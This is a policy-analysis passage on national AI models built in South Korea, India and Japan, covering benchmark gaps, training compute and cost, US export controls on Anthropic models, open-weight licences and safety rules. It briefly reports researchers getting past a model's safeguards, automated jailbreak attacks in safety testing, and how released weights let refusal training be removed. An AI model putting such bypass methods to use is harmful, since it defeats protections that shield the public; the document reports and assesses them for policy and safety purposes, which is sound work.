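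Sarvam 105B came out in early 2026. Sarvam compared it with four larger models from the spring of 2025, and all four scored higher at fixing software, from 48.9 to 68.1. So it was at least nine months behind on that skill, and probably much more. It did better in competition mathematics, where it scored 88.3, between DeepSeek R1's 87.5 and OpenAI o4-mini's 92.7. Sarvam says it chose older rivals because other labs trained their newest models with far larger clusters and budgets. That is a reasonable way to judge Sarvam's engineers, but it doesn't compare the model with the frontier.

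General reports' estimate that open-weight models lag the frontier by less than a year applies to the best of them, which are still Chinese. In early 2026 the top open-weight model on the index was GLM-4.7, which scored 42 against the leader's 51, or 82%. In August GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 53, or 84% of the top score. Motif 3, the best Korean model, scored six points below those two, so it trailed the Chinese open models as well as the closed American ones.

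Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that works on the risks of superintelligent AI, thought that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the United States and that the next closest actor after those two countries would need "a couple of years" (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). If Motif 3's score is a fair measure of its ability, the second estimate already looks too long. But catching up with last year's models is easier than going beyond them, particularly for a developer that can learn from what the leaders have published.

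After its release, an open model falls further behind the frontier until its builder releases another. Motif has lost the public chips it used to train this model.

### Training compute

By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, Motif 3's pre-training took

$$6 \times 13.2\times10^{9} \times 12.5\times10^{12} \approx 9.9\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The table sets this beside Sarvam 105B and two well-known open-weight models, for which the figures are Scher and colleagues'.

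| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of California's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 7.4 × 10²³ | 0.7% |
| Motif 3 | 13.2 billion | 12.5 trillion | 9.9 × 10²³ | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | – | about 4 × 10²⁴ | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | – | about 5 × 10²⁴ | 5% |

None of these national models would count as a frontier model under California's law. Scher and colleagues propose far lower thresholds, with an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²² FLOP. They chose the 10²⁴ limit partly because many near-frontier models of 2025 were only slightly above it.

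Motif 3's estimated training compute is 1% below that ban's 10²⁴ threshold, a gap much smaller than the error in the estimate. The estimate also covers only pre-training. Motif then fine-tuned the model on complete problem-solving sessions, trained seven specialist versions and merged their skills into one model, and any of these stages could have taken the total past 10²⁴. An agreement would have to specify which stages count toward the limit.

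The choice of tokenizer could also put a model on either side of the proposed limit, even with the same training text. Motif Technologies says its tokenizer fits more text into each token than the four others it tested, any of which would have turned the same data into more than 15 trillion tokens. At 15 trillion tokens, pre-training would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

The other Korean teams have not all published both numbers that the formula needs, but it is possible to work out what would take them past 10²⁴:

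- K-EXAONE 2.0 has 37 billion active parameters, going by its full name, and would pass the line after 4.5 trillion tokens.
- A.X K2 read about 8.2 trillion tokens and would pass it with more than 20 billion active parameters, or 3% of its total.
- Solar Open 2 read about 12 trillion and would need 14 billion active parameters, or nearly 6% of its total.

LG's model is almost certainly over the threshold, since the other teams all used far more than 4.5 trillion tokens. SK Telecom's model is probably over it too, and Upstage's could be on either side.

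Japan's models span a wider range in how many training tokens they would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Fujitsu's Kozuchi PHOTON uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so it would have to train on 56 trillion tokens, which is very unlikely. The older LLM-jp-3 uses all 172 billion of its parameters for every token, so it would need 970 billion tokens, slightly fewer than the first version of Singapore's SEA-LION was trained on.

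Training compute is a poor guide to how these models rank. LG probably used more than Motif, but its model scored 16 points lower. OpenAI used about seven times as much on GPT-OSS-120B as Sarvam did on its 105B model, yet Sarvam's model scored higher on several of the tests Sarvam used to compare them. Compute still limits how far a small developer can go, because the best models of 2026 presumably used well over 10²⁶ FLOP, and no Korean, Indian or Japanese developer has yet shown that it can manage a training run a hundred times the size of Motif's.

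### What the $15 million covers

Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million. The figure doesn't come from Motif's accounts, but a rough check supports it. Motif had 768 B200s for about five months, and renting them at the Korean ministry's rate of a little under $7 per chip per hour would have cost about $19 million. The estimate is therefore plausible as a total for everything Motif did with its publicly provided chips.

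The final pre-training run was a small part of that. Suppose each B200 sustained 7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about a third of its advertised maximum at 16-bit precision. Then

$$\frac{9.9\times10^{23}}{7\times10^{14}\times 3600} \approx 393{,}000\ \text{GPU-hours}$$

Motif's training run comes to three weeks on 768 chips and about $2.7 million. The other $12 million or so would have gone on experiments, post-training and idle time. A country that wanted to copy Motif would therefore need to budget several times the cost of one training run.

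The estimate leaves out salaries, data and the earlier models on which the team gained its experience. The data would be the hardest part to pay for. About 70% of Motif 3's pre-training data comes from Nemotron, Nvidia's free collection of datasets, and most of the fine-tuning data comes from the same family. Motif also used Nvidia's free software for reinforcement learning, and attention and prediction methods that DeepSeek had published. Kan and colleagues point out that Motif 3 beats Nvidia's open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, so using Nvidia's data evidently doesn't limit other developers to the performance of Nvidia's model.

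Kan and colleagues conclude that training a near-frontier model is "well within budget for every major nation state". That is hard to dispute for the chips, but Motif's price depended on other companies' gifts and on a team that had already worked together at Moreh, and not every country has such a team. Without the public chips, computing alone would have taken nearly all the money Motif had raised from investors.

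### Reasons to distrust the scores

Some developers have been accused of training their models for the test. Kim (2026), in *Motif Ranks First in ‘AA’ Category in Dokpamo’s Second Evaluation*, reports that Motif admitted buying datasets related to the Artificial Analysis index. Motif denied cramming for the test and said its model also did well in categories where the data didn't help. SK Telecom and LG had confirmed that they bought no such data. Someone also anonymously accused LG online, without proof, of tuning K-EXAONE to a particular Korean test.

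Motif's technical report describes training that matches the index more subtly. The index measures professional work, tool use, reasoning over long documents and recalling facts without guessing, and Motif trained specialist versions of its model on much the same things. One produced spreadsheets, slides and reports, which another AI model judged against a reference. Another answered hard questions, earning 1 point for a correct answer, about two-thirds for a partial one, a third for declining to answer and nothing for a wrong one. These skills are useful, and customers want models that admit ignorance, but a model trained on what an index measures will probably look better on the index than on other work.

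Training Motif 3 to admit ignorance seems to have had a large effect. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, it answers 30.1% of questions correctly, compared with 42.9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a companion score for avoiding false answers, Motif gets 71.6 and DeepSeek 5.9. DeepSeek's model knows more, but it nearly always guesses when it doesn't know the answer. An index that gives credit for caution therefore narrows the gap between the two models, though someone looking for dangerous information would care mainly about the share of correct answers.

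Other evidence favours Motif. When it built its software-engineering specialist, it left out tasks whose starting code overlapped with SWE-bench and discarded solutions obtained by looking up the official fix. It also came first among the four Korean teams in six of the index's nine categories, and one purchased dataset would not easily explain so broad a lead.

Public trials showed weaknesses that did not appear in the Artificial Analysis index, whose questions are in English. In July a trial version of Motif 3 garbled a line of the Korean national anthem and mixed meaningless English words into the lyrics. When asked for the anthem's fourth verse, Upstage's trial model made one up.

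The other reason for doubt is that these models may have learned from stronger ones. Motif's last training stage was a form of distillation from its own seven specialist models, so that stage brought in nothing from abroad. But Motif's borrowed data includes synthetic questions and answers and instruction-style text, and other developers' models presumably wrote much of it. Motif also built some of its hardest training questions from ones that GPT and Claude models often failed. Sarvam says it produced all the answers in its fine-tuning data internally. It used open models to discard exercises that were too easy or too hard.

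A developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers and gain the skills that benchmarks test much faster than it could develop them alone. When it does, its lag in months shows how quickly it can follow, but is a poor guide to how long it would take to reach the same level without a stronger model to learn from.

### Whether the gap is widening

On 2 October 2026, Vice Minister Ryu said that since Anthropic's Mythos in April the pace of improvement had risen "exponentially, and the gap has widened", according to Korea JoongAng Daily. He had a reason to stress the gap, because he was defending a request for 4.7 trillion won. But his own ministry had set the target of 95% of frontier performance, so the admission was awkward, which makes it more believable.

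The best Korean model had 62% of the index's top score in December 2025 and 75% in August 2026, which seems to contradict him. But those shares come from different versions of the index with different tests, so they aren't enough to show whether he is right.

Korean developers may have followed the leaders as quickly as before and still fallen further behind in ability, which can happen when the leaders speed up. A developer that stays eight months behind will trail by 8 points if the best score rises by one point a month, and by 16 points if it rises by two.

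Rankings such as South Korea's third place don't show how far a country's models are from the frontier. Money Today attributes third place to the number of competitive Korean developers, not to a model that has caught up with the best. Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential adviser on AI, said the country was second in open-weight models, according to Kim (2026), in *AAII*. Kim also reports that Korean models have about 300 to 750 billion parameters, while frontier models have several trillion. Size alone is weak evidence, since Qwen 3.8 27B has less than a tenth of Motif 3's parameters and scored five points higher in August.

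### Tests of dangerous capabilities

None of these measures directly shows whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. To find out, evaluators have to test the relevant skills, for example by asking a model to find the mistake in a failed virology experiment, or by seeing how far it can break into a simulated company network. They compare the results with those of experts, beginners or other models. For an open-weight model, they should also test a copy retrained to stop refusing requests.

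None of the 16 results on Motif's model card is of this kind, nor is any result in the benchmark tables of Sarvam's launch post. Both companies describe training their models to respond safely to harmful requests, and Sarvam used automated attacks to find prompts that got past its safeguards. This work affects whether a model complies with harmful requests but doesn't remove the underlying capability, and Motif Technologies has also published the weights from before it. The NIA's tests for the Korean competition included safety, but the ministry released one combined mark for all of them. Fujitsu's single average for Kozuchi PHOTON provides no evidence either way. Companies or governments may have run tests privately, but readers cannot judge the second premise from unpublished results.

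General benchmarks give some indication of how well these models might perform on harmful tasks. Terminal-Bench, which has models carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, is closer to hacking than most tests. Motif 3 scored 74.9 on it. Of the five Chinese models on Motif's model card, only Qwen 3.7 Max scored higher, by 0.1 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 64.0. Motif 3 scored lowest of the six on two science benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and a test of scientific programming. If these scores carry over to harmful tasks, Motif 3 is closer to the frontier for cyberattacks than for biological or chemical weapons.

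A model that can get a beginner past the hardest step in making a weapon stays dangerous however far it falls behind the newest models. In 2025 Anthropic warned about this sort of risk from Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule the risk out. In Sarvam's table, Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model released alongside Opus 4, scores 66.6 at fixing software, 75.4 on graduate-level science and 9.6 on Humanity's Last Exam. Motif reports 76.2, 83.4 and 37.0 for Motif 3. None of these tests measures whether a model could help make a weapon, so the scores don't show that Motif 3 could. But Opus 4, a closed model that probably scores lower than Motif 3, got a serious examination before release, and Motif 3's card shows no sign of one.

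The extra risk from Motif 3 is probably small for now, since people can already download stronger Chinese models. It would be larger if Chinese developers stopped releasing them. Sarvam 105B and the Japanese models are a less urgent concern, judging by the little their builders have published.

Testing the models for dangerous capabilities would cost far less than training them did. A public agency already tests every finalist for the Korean ministry, so the ministry could add these tests to the next round and publish the results before the weights are released.

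## Whether to build, adapt or buy

Most national builders depend on public money or public chips, so how many of them last will depend on whether governments keep thinking that a home-built model is worth the expense. The case for building has four premises:

1. A foreign government or company can withdraw access to its AI services.
2. Foreign developers can restrict their open weights or stop publishing new ones.
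3. Only the ability to train models at home protects a country against both.
4. The cost is bearable.

### The American restrictions of 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave only about fifty organisations access, through a cybersecurity program called Project Glasswing. The think tank ORF Middle East attributes this to the model's unusual skill at finding weaknesses in software, including some in the OpenBSD operating system that had survived 27 years of expert testing. Anthropic soon wanted to extend access to 120 organisations. The White House objected, citing the risk of misuse and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Newsquawk's *Anthropic looks to give more companies and organizations access*, citing a Nikkei report, says the expansion would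 have included Japan and that officials feared it would leave too little computing power for the US government.

Foreign governments could do little about this. Germany's central bank publicly asked for European access, and India's finance minister called an emergency meeting on the threat to banks. A Singaporean minister told parliament that the government had no direct access and advised, "do not assume that we will always have early access to every frontier model".

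In June the US government went further and cut off access to a model that people were already using. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department put both under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the order covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons, which included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

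The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify some software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government did lift the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including foreign ones, when the controls ended.

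National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known time the US has used export controls on a particular frontier model. The same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

The first premise is therefore true, but the June order is weaker support for building at home than it looks. It lasted 18 days and did not cover Anthropic's other models, so a company in Seoul or Mumbai could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. Foreigners could not replace Mythos, but no national program could have supplied anything like it. A home-built model of today's quality would be useful if a country lost ordinary AI services, but so far countries have lost access only to the strongest models, and a home-built model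 would help much less with that.

### What Kimi K3's licence restricts

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on 27 July 2026. By Moonshot's own benchmarks, its performance came close to Fable 5's. Kimi K2's licence had required little beyond displaying the model's name in very large commercial products, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). K3's licence also restricts "model as a service" businesses, which sell others access to a model and let them control its inputs, settings or training data. If such a business and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million a year, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use, according to *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* (The Indian Express).

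The threshold counts all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from Kimi. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (周, 2026) gives the example of a startup that owes Moonshot nothing even though all of its $19 million in revenue comes from selling access to models. A cloud company with $10 billion in revenue would need an agreement with Moonshot as soon as it offered K3 to customers.

A ministry that runs K3 for its own staff is exempt from the clause, as is a company that builds the model into a feature of its app. A national cloud provider that rents K3 out to local businesses may have to negotiate. India's Sarvam already hosts Moonshot models for its customers, so the clause could affect the company as it grows.

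In *Kimi's Tightrope*, Graham Webster and Kevin Xu call the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Some specialists fall below it. SiliconFlow, which 周 describes as China's largest independent supplier of this kind, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025.

Other Chinese developers have made different choices. Alibaba added a revenue threshold to the licence for its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, but kept the 27-billion-parameter version under Apache 2.0. MiniMax replaced a ban on commercial use with a $20 million threshold. DeepSeek kept V4-Pro under the MIT licence and raised the peak-hour price of its own service instead. Countries that adapt models have lost little so far because they mostly use the smaller ones, as Singapore does.

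K3's licence is good evidence that developers will restrict commercial use, but only weak evidence that they will stop publishing their models. A better reason to worry that they will stop is financial. An analyst at Counterpoint Research, quoted in Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay*, considers open release a strong way to distribute a model but not a complete business model.

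The American government could also disrupt the supply of Chinese open models. White House officials accuse Moonshot of distilling Fable and of training K3 on restricted Nvidia hardware. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* says the company has not publicly responded. If the accusations are true, Chinese open models depend partly on American models and chips, so Washington could slow their development without Beijing's agreement.

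Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source* that K3's release also set off a debate in Silicon Valley about banning Chinese open models. Webster and Xu say that the US government was considering ways to block or discourage the use of these models in the United States, and that K3's licence adds to that risk. A cloud company that shares revenue with Moonshot has a contract that the US government could forbid, whereas someone who downloads the model for free has no business relationship with Moonshot. If the government did forbid such contracts, foreign customers who use Kimi through an American cloud would lose access too.

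### Whether training at home is the only protection

A country with its own chips can keep running a downloaded model whatever happens abroad, but the model becomes outdated. Training a model at home becomes useful only once domestic developers can make a better one than the downloaded model.

Suppose a national builder is six months behind the best downloadable models and all foreign supply stops tomorrow. For the first six months, the foreign weights already stored are still better than anything the builder can produce. After that the builder pulls ahead, if it can keep up its pace without new foreign models to learn from. A short interruption like the one in June would be over long before then.

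The value of a home builder as insurance can be put roughly as

$$p \times L \times (h - f) > c$$

where *p* is the yearly chance of a serious cut-off, *L* is what it would cost the country with no substitute at all, *h* and *f* are the shares of that loss that a home-built model and the best stored foreign model would each prevent, and *c* is the yearly cost of the program. Take invented figures of $20 billion for *L*, $100 million for *c* and a 10-point advantage for the home model. The program then pays for itself if the chance of a cut-off is above 5% a year:

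$$\frac{\$100\text{ million}}{\$20\text{ billion} \times 0.10} = 0.05$$

But if the stored model is as good as the domestic one, *h* − *f* is zero and the insurance is worthless, however likely a cut-off is. That is roughly South Korea's position today, since the best Chinese open models still beat the best Korean one. The calculation leaves out other benefits, such as trained engineers, better handling of local languages and more bargaining power.

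Training models at home also doesn't protect a country from losing its supply of chips. Brookings suggests that middle powers jointly stockpile advanced chips, which would at least give them time to respond to a cutoff.

The training also doesn't have to happen at home. Leicht suggests that a group of close allies could keep one developer a little behind the frontier as a shared fallback, with France's Mistral as the European candidate. The word "only" in the third premise is therefore too strong, but a country still needs someone it can trust to keep the ability to train models. That would justify a handful of builders, perhaps one for each group of allies, rather than one for every government that wants to be safe. However, allies can fall out, and a government that worries about relying on the United States may also worry about relying on France.

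### Which model is affordable

The fourth premise is true of models like Motif 3 or Sarvam 105B, which cost tens of millions of dollars or less to train, but not of frontier models. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. Leicht writes that the most ambitious middle-power projects would only match the computing capacity the United States had a year earlier.

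Advocates of national programs sometimes cite the budget of a cheap model alongside the benefits of an expensive one. A $15 million model might be enough for a government that wants a decent assistant for civil servants, in its own language and on its own machines, but the government cannot use it to defend its banks against Mythos-class attacks.

Leicht thinks the money is the lesser problem. In his view, a government is in the most dangerous position when it understands that AI matters but believes a local champion is on its way to the frontier, because this "fails extraordinarily slowly". Ministers who have announced a few hundred million in funding will find reasons to wait another year, and they may push companies and public offices to use the local product even when it is worse.

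South Korea's plan for public chatbots and Japan's target for the use of Noetra's models both carry this risk. The blind comparisons at Japan's Digital Agency are better because they test domestic models against those already in use.

### Adapting open models

The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) argues that building national models from scratch is "often an inefficient use of resources", because such models soon become obsolete and most of the economic value comes from using AI rather than owning the model. The institute would rather governments funded shared software tools, national datasets, sector-specific tests and the skills to adapt and run open models, and used public purchasing to create demand.

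Ukraine has taken this route and is fine-tuning Google's open-weight Gemma into a national language model. In the report's foreword, its acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, writes that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". This is a sensible choice for a country at war with little money to spare. If Google stops publishing models, the engineers can move their data and methods to another base model, as engineers in Singapore and Taiwan have done.

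An adapted model becomes outdated as fast as one built from scratch, but repeating the work costs far less. Adaptation does, however, depend on somebody continuing to publish good base models. The institute argues that its case holds even if the gap between open and proprietary models widens, because efficiency and adaptability will still matter. That seems right for most office work. The argument is less convincing if new open models stop appearing altogether, and the institute made it in February, before K3's licence and the American debate about bans.

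It does warn that a country adopting a free model may still become dependent on the hardware and cloud services that come with it. Huawei, for example, has sold DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa.

### Importing the best models

Leicht also advises against trying to build frontier models, but for almost the opposite reason. He thinks middle powers need AI close to the best available. Companies with slightly worse models may lose markets, regulators may be overwhelmed by AI-written filings and legal challenges, and attackers may have better tools than defenders. Open models are usually a generation behind, and he doesn't trust developers to keep publishing them.

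His solution is to exchange computing for access. A middle power would host data centres, and in return its government would negotiate guaranteed access for public bodies and terms for private firms. He distinguishes three risks that the contracts should address:

- The supplier raises prices or offers a worse product. The remedy is to be able to switch to another.
- The supplier rations access because it needs the computing power elsewhere. Several suppliers in different places reduce this risk, as do chips at home.
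- The supplier cuts the country off. Secure national infrastructure for the most sensitive uses helps, along with the allied fallback.

He thinks a complete cut-off is very unlikely, because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business. Rationing may be more likely. The White House objected to wider Mythos access partly because it wanted to save computing power for its own use.

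The June order exposes a weakness in such deals, because Anthropic had to obey it on the evening the letter arrived, whatever it had promised its customers. A contract with a developer is therefore worth little unless it also binds the US government. Leicht wants government-backed agreements, but he notes that the most promising template, a technology deal between Britain and the United States, has stalled. In *The Awareness Gap*, he had predicted that Washington might one day control who could use American models, though he thought the Trump administration was not yet much inclined to do so.

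Chatham House describes a similar choice, "alignment", in which a country commits to one superpower in exchange for access. Its main example is the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre project. The June order applied to all foreign persons, so the UAE was not exempt despite this close partnership. For technically strong countries, Chatham House offers the alternative of hedging, which means combining foreign suppliers with some domestic capacity, as Japan does. Hedging takes a lot of expertise, and buying from every supplier may make them all suspicious.

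### A shared laboratory or a third stack

In the Taipei Times, Jacob Taylor of Brookings and Joshua Tan of the research group Metagov propose that middle powers build together through an "Airbus for AI". The name refers to the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with Boeing. A public–private laboratory would pre-train open base models, and national laboratories and companies would adapt them. Firms such as Mistral and Cohere could then move up to 70% of their pre-training money to other work.

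Their precedent is a coalition that runs the Swiss model Apertus for public use on computers in several countries, including Switzerland, Singapore and Australia. Sharing machines to run a finished model is much easier than agreeing on where to train the next one, what data to use and who gets the jobs. Slow decisions by committee would also do more damage than in aircraft manufacturing, because an airliner sells for decades while a base model may be out of date within a year. A company that gave up most of its pre-training would gradually lose the skill that makes it useful as a fallback. The merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha is a more modest version of the idea and probably easier to carry out.

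A still broader option would be a "third stack" of open models, chips and common standards that countries could use instead of American or Chinese ones. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based partly on a June 2026 workshop, argues that this is viable only if a coalition agrees on standards and pools its purchasing. It predicts that each member would be tempted by a better deal of its own, and that Washington would offer such deals to prevent an alternative from forming.

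Brookings reports some evidence of that pressure. A draft State Department letter says that countries in Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative that Japan and South Korea have joined, cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not determine whether the department would send it.

Brookings recommends pooling only what needs scale, such as large training runs and testing, while each country controls its own applications. Middle powers would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and other systems where buyers care which country's law governs the operator, and they would use foreign open models where these are safe and cheap. The plan looks sensible but badly underfunded. Brookings estimates that even this would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national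 funds could plausibly supply tens of billions.

Specialisation, another of Chatham House's options, avoids the cost of training a model. The Netherlands has influence because ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Leicht wants middle powers to use such positions aggressively in negotiations, whereas Brookings thinks that treating them as weapons would provoke the confrontation they are meant to prevent. The Stanford memo adds that a country may be able to use its leverage only once, because the other side will then look for another supplier.

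### What would settle the disagreement

Much of this dispute comes down to two predictions.

| View | Do countries need the best models? | How serious is the risk to access? |
|---|---|---|
| Tony Blair Institute | Mostly not, because value comes from adapting and using AI | The main worry is being tied to one supplier |
| Leicht | Yes, because small differences will decide competition | A cut-off is remote, but rationing is plausible |
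| Taylor and Tan | Yes, and pooled resources could close the gap | Serious enough to need shared infrastructure |
| Brookings | Not for every use, and no coalition could match the leaders | Real, as the June order showed |

The first prediction is about how fast the gap with the frontier will grow. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, according to ORF Middle East. ORF considers Chinese open models good enough for most business uses. Repeating the measurement on the same tests would show whether the lag is growing, but governments need trials on real work to learn whether it matters. If officials in blind comparisons can't tell an open model eight months behind the frontier from the newest closed one, the Tony Blair Institute is right about most of the civil service.

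Security needs its own trial, in which defenders with the older model face attackers with the newer one on a simulated network. If the defenders usually lose, Leicht's case for importing the best models becomes much stronger, as does the case against relying on a national model that is further behind.

The other prediction, about cut-offs, is harder to test because it depends on a few people in Washington, but the next export order will provide some evidence. If it exempts allies, that would suggest June's order was broad because it was rushed. If it comes during a trade dispute, or covers older models in everyday use, governments would have a much better reason to build. Middle powers could find out sooner by asking for a written guarantee, such as six months' notice before Washington suspends a service that their hospitals or ministries use. If even close allies can't get that, middle powers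 should put the chance of a cut-off well above Leicht's estimate.

Neither answer would quickly change the number of builders. South Korea and Japan have already committed billions, and the political damage from admitting a mistake, which Leicht describes, would probably keep their programs going for some years even if the arguments for them proved wrong.

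## What safety duties and agreements bind the builders

The governments behind these programs will probably keep funding them, but so far they have asked the builders for little on safety in return. South Korea has a binding AI law, but its compute-based duties probably don't cover any model that Korean companies have published. Japan and India rely mostly on guidance, and no treaty limits what developers in any of the three countries may train or release.

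### What LG tests for

*K-EXAONE Technical Report* (Choi, Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes two safety benchmarks that LG ran on its first entry in the Korean competition. One was WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful prompts. The other was LG's own KGC-Safety, which has 2,260 test cases, ten for each of 226 kinds of risk. LG sorts these risks into four groups: threats to life and basic rights, threats to social order, subjects that are sensitive in Korea, and future risks from new technology. Each kind of risk has five criteria, and a reply that breaks any of them fails. Another AI model grades the replies in both tests.

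LG's published example is a leading question that suggests North Korean defectors are not really South Korean citizens and asks how the law should treat them differently. A reply fails if it denies that they are citizens with equal rights. American and Chinese developers are unlikely to test for this, so it makes sense for a Korean builder to do so. But this kind of question doesn't test whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen. Even LG's examples of future risks are things such as manipulating digital identities and bypassing an AI system's safeguards.

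| Model | KGC-Safety | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE (LG) | 96.1 | 89.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 92.5 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 66.2 | 85.5 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (LG's previous model) | 58.0 | 62.8 |

The original K-EXAONE came first on LG's own safety test and second on the public one, and LG claimed "high reliability across diverse risk categories" in its model card. Its score on a third test, ROK-Fortress, gives reason to doubt that claim. The test assesses safety in geopolitically sensitive contexts, and LG AI Research reported the scores when it released K-EXAONE 2.0. The original model scored only 60.9, compared with 86.1 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5. K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 89.5 on ROK-Fortress and 99.8 on KGC-Safety, and LG gave the average of the two in its launch announcement. The improvement may well be real, but the original model's results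 show that a high score on a developer's own safety test may not carry over to someone else's.

KGC-Safety and WildJailbreak both measure whether a model's replies are safe. A model that knew a lot about weapons could get a perfect score by refusing to discuss them. As with Motif 3 and Sarvam 105B, the published results don't show what the model could do if someone removed its refusals.

Larger developers have not always done better. *Beyond the Binary* found no common standard in 2025 for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. France's Mistral had published a framework for moderating what users type in, but nothing on testing for dangerous capabilities.

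The licence for the first K-EXAONE gave LG something like a power of recall. If a user broke the terms, LG could end the agreement, and the user then had to destroy every copy and prove it in writing. LG gave up this power when it switched to the Apache licence for K-EXAONE 2.0.

### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues have made the most detailed comparison of the rules that middle powers apply to general-purpose AI. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites for twenty jurisdictions, including South Korea, Japan, India and the EU. They divided each law, guideline or strategy into provisions and recorded who has to do what, and with what legal force. They looked at four areas: assessing serious risks, testing models, banning uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a full search found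 nothing in an area, they recorded that as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

The search found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas. But only 22% of the provisions (about 84) are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those.

The provisions on testing are especially weak. Of 136, only six are binding, and 90 let the party being tested assess itself. Most of those that call for a test don't say what counts as passing. Only two call for human-uplift testing, the most relevant test for weapons risks, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Both are in EU or British documents.

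The researchers also found 127 prohibitions. Of these, 90 ban a use of AI and only 24 ban a capability. Just one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The emphasis on use is a particular problem for open-weight models. A government can enforce a ban on certain uses against a company that runs a service in its territory, but it can't do much about someone abroad who has downloaded Motif 3. For these models, the most important duties are those that apply before release, and fewer than a third of the provisions on risk assessment apply that early.

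The study is a working paper with important limits. It counts provisions, which shows how much a government has written on a subject but not how strict its rules are. It excludes defence, national security and companies' voluntary commitments. None of the researchers was fluent in Korean, so they relied on AI-assisted translation and expert checks for South Korea's law, which matters most here.

Their starting assumption that middle powers must govern models built elsewhere, by companies they cannot license or tax, also doesn't fit national builders well. It holds for South Korea's position towards OpenAI, but not towards LG. The South Korean, Indian and Japanese governments can all regulate their own builders directly, and they pay for many of the chips.

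### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. According to Schwab and colleagues, South Korea is the only country in the sample that has imposed binding duties on providers of general-purpose AI on its own initiative (France and Germany get theirs from the EU). The Act and its Enforcement Decree require AI businesses to assess and manage risks, in some cases before release. A model can come under the stricter rules because of its training compute or because the government designates it, and only the EU has a similar system.

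It is less clear whether the Act makes developers test their models. According to the study's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. But the study's chapter on evaluation lists Article 30 of the Korean Act as one of two binding provisions that do apply to the company that built the model. The chapter probably reflects the researchers' findings better, since it names the article. They may have thought the duty too weak to mention in the abstract.

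The compute threshold matters more for now, because it determines which builders face the stricter duties. LG has published the figure for its first K-EXAONE, which had 23 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 11 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times 23\times10^{9} \times 11\times10^{12} \approx 1.52\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is about 15% of the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and 1.5% of California's threshold of 10²⁶. K-EXAONE 2.0 is larger, but with 37 billion active parameters it would have needed 45 trillion training tokens to reach even the EU's threshold. The other Korean teams that have published a figure used between 8 and 13 trillion tokens. A Korean threshold as high as the EU's or California's would therefore exclude every model in the competition. To cover them, it would have to be close to 10²⁴, the level at which Scher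 and colleagues would ban training.

The frontier program is a different matter. Suppose its 10,000 GPUs ran no faster than the 7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second assumed earlier for Motif's older chips. They would pass the EU's threshold in

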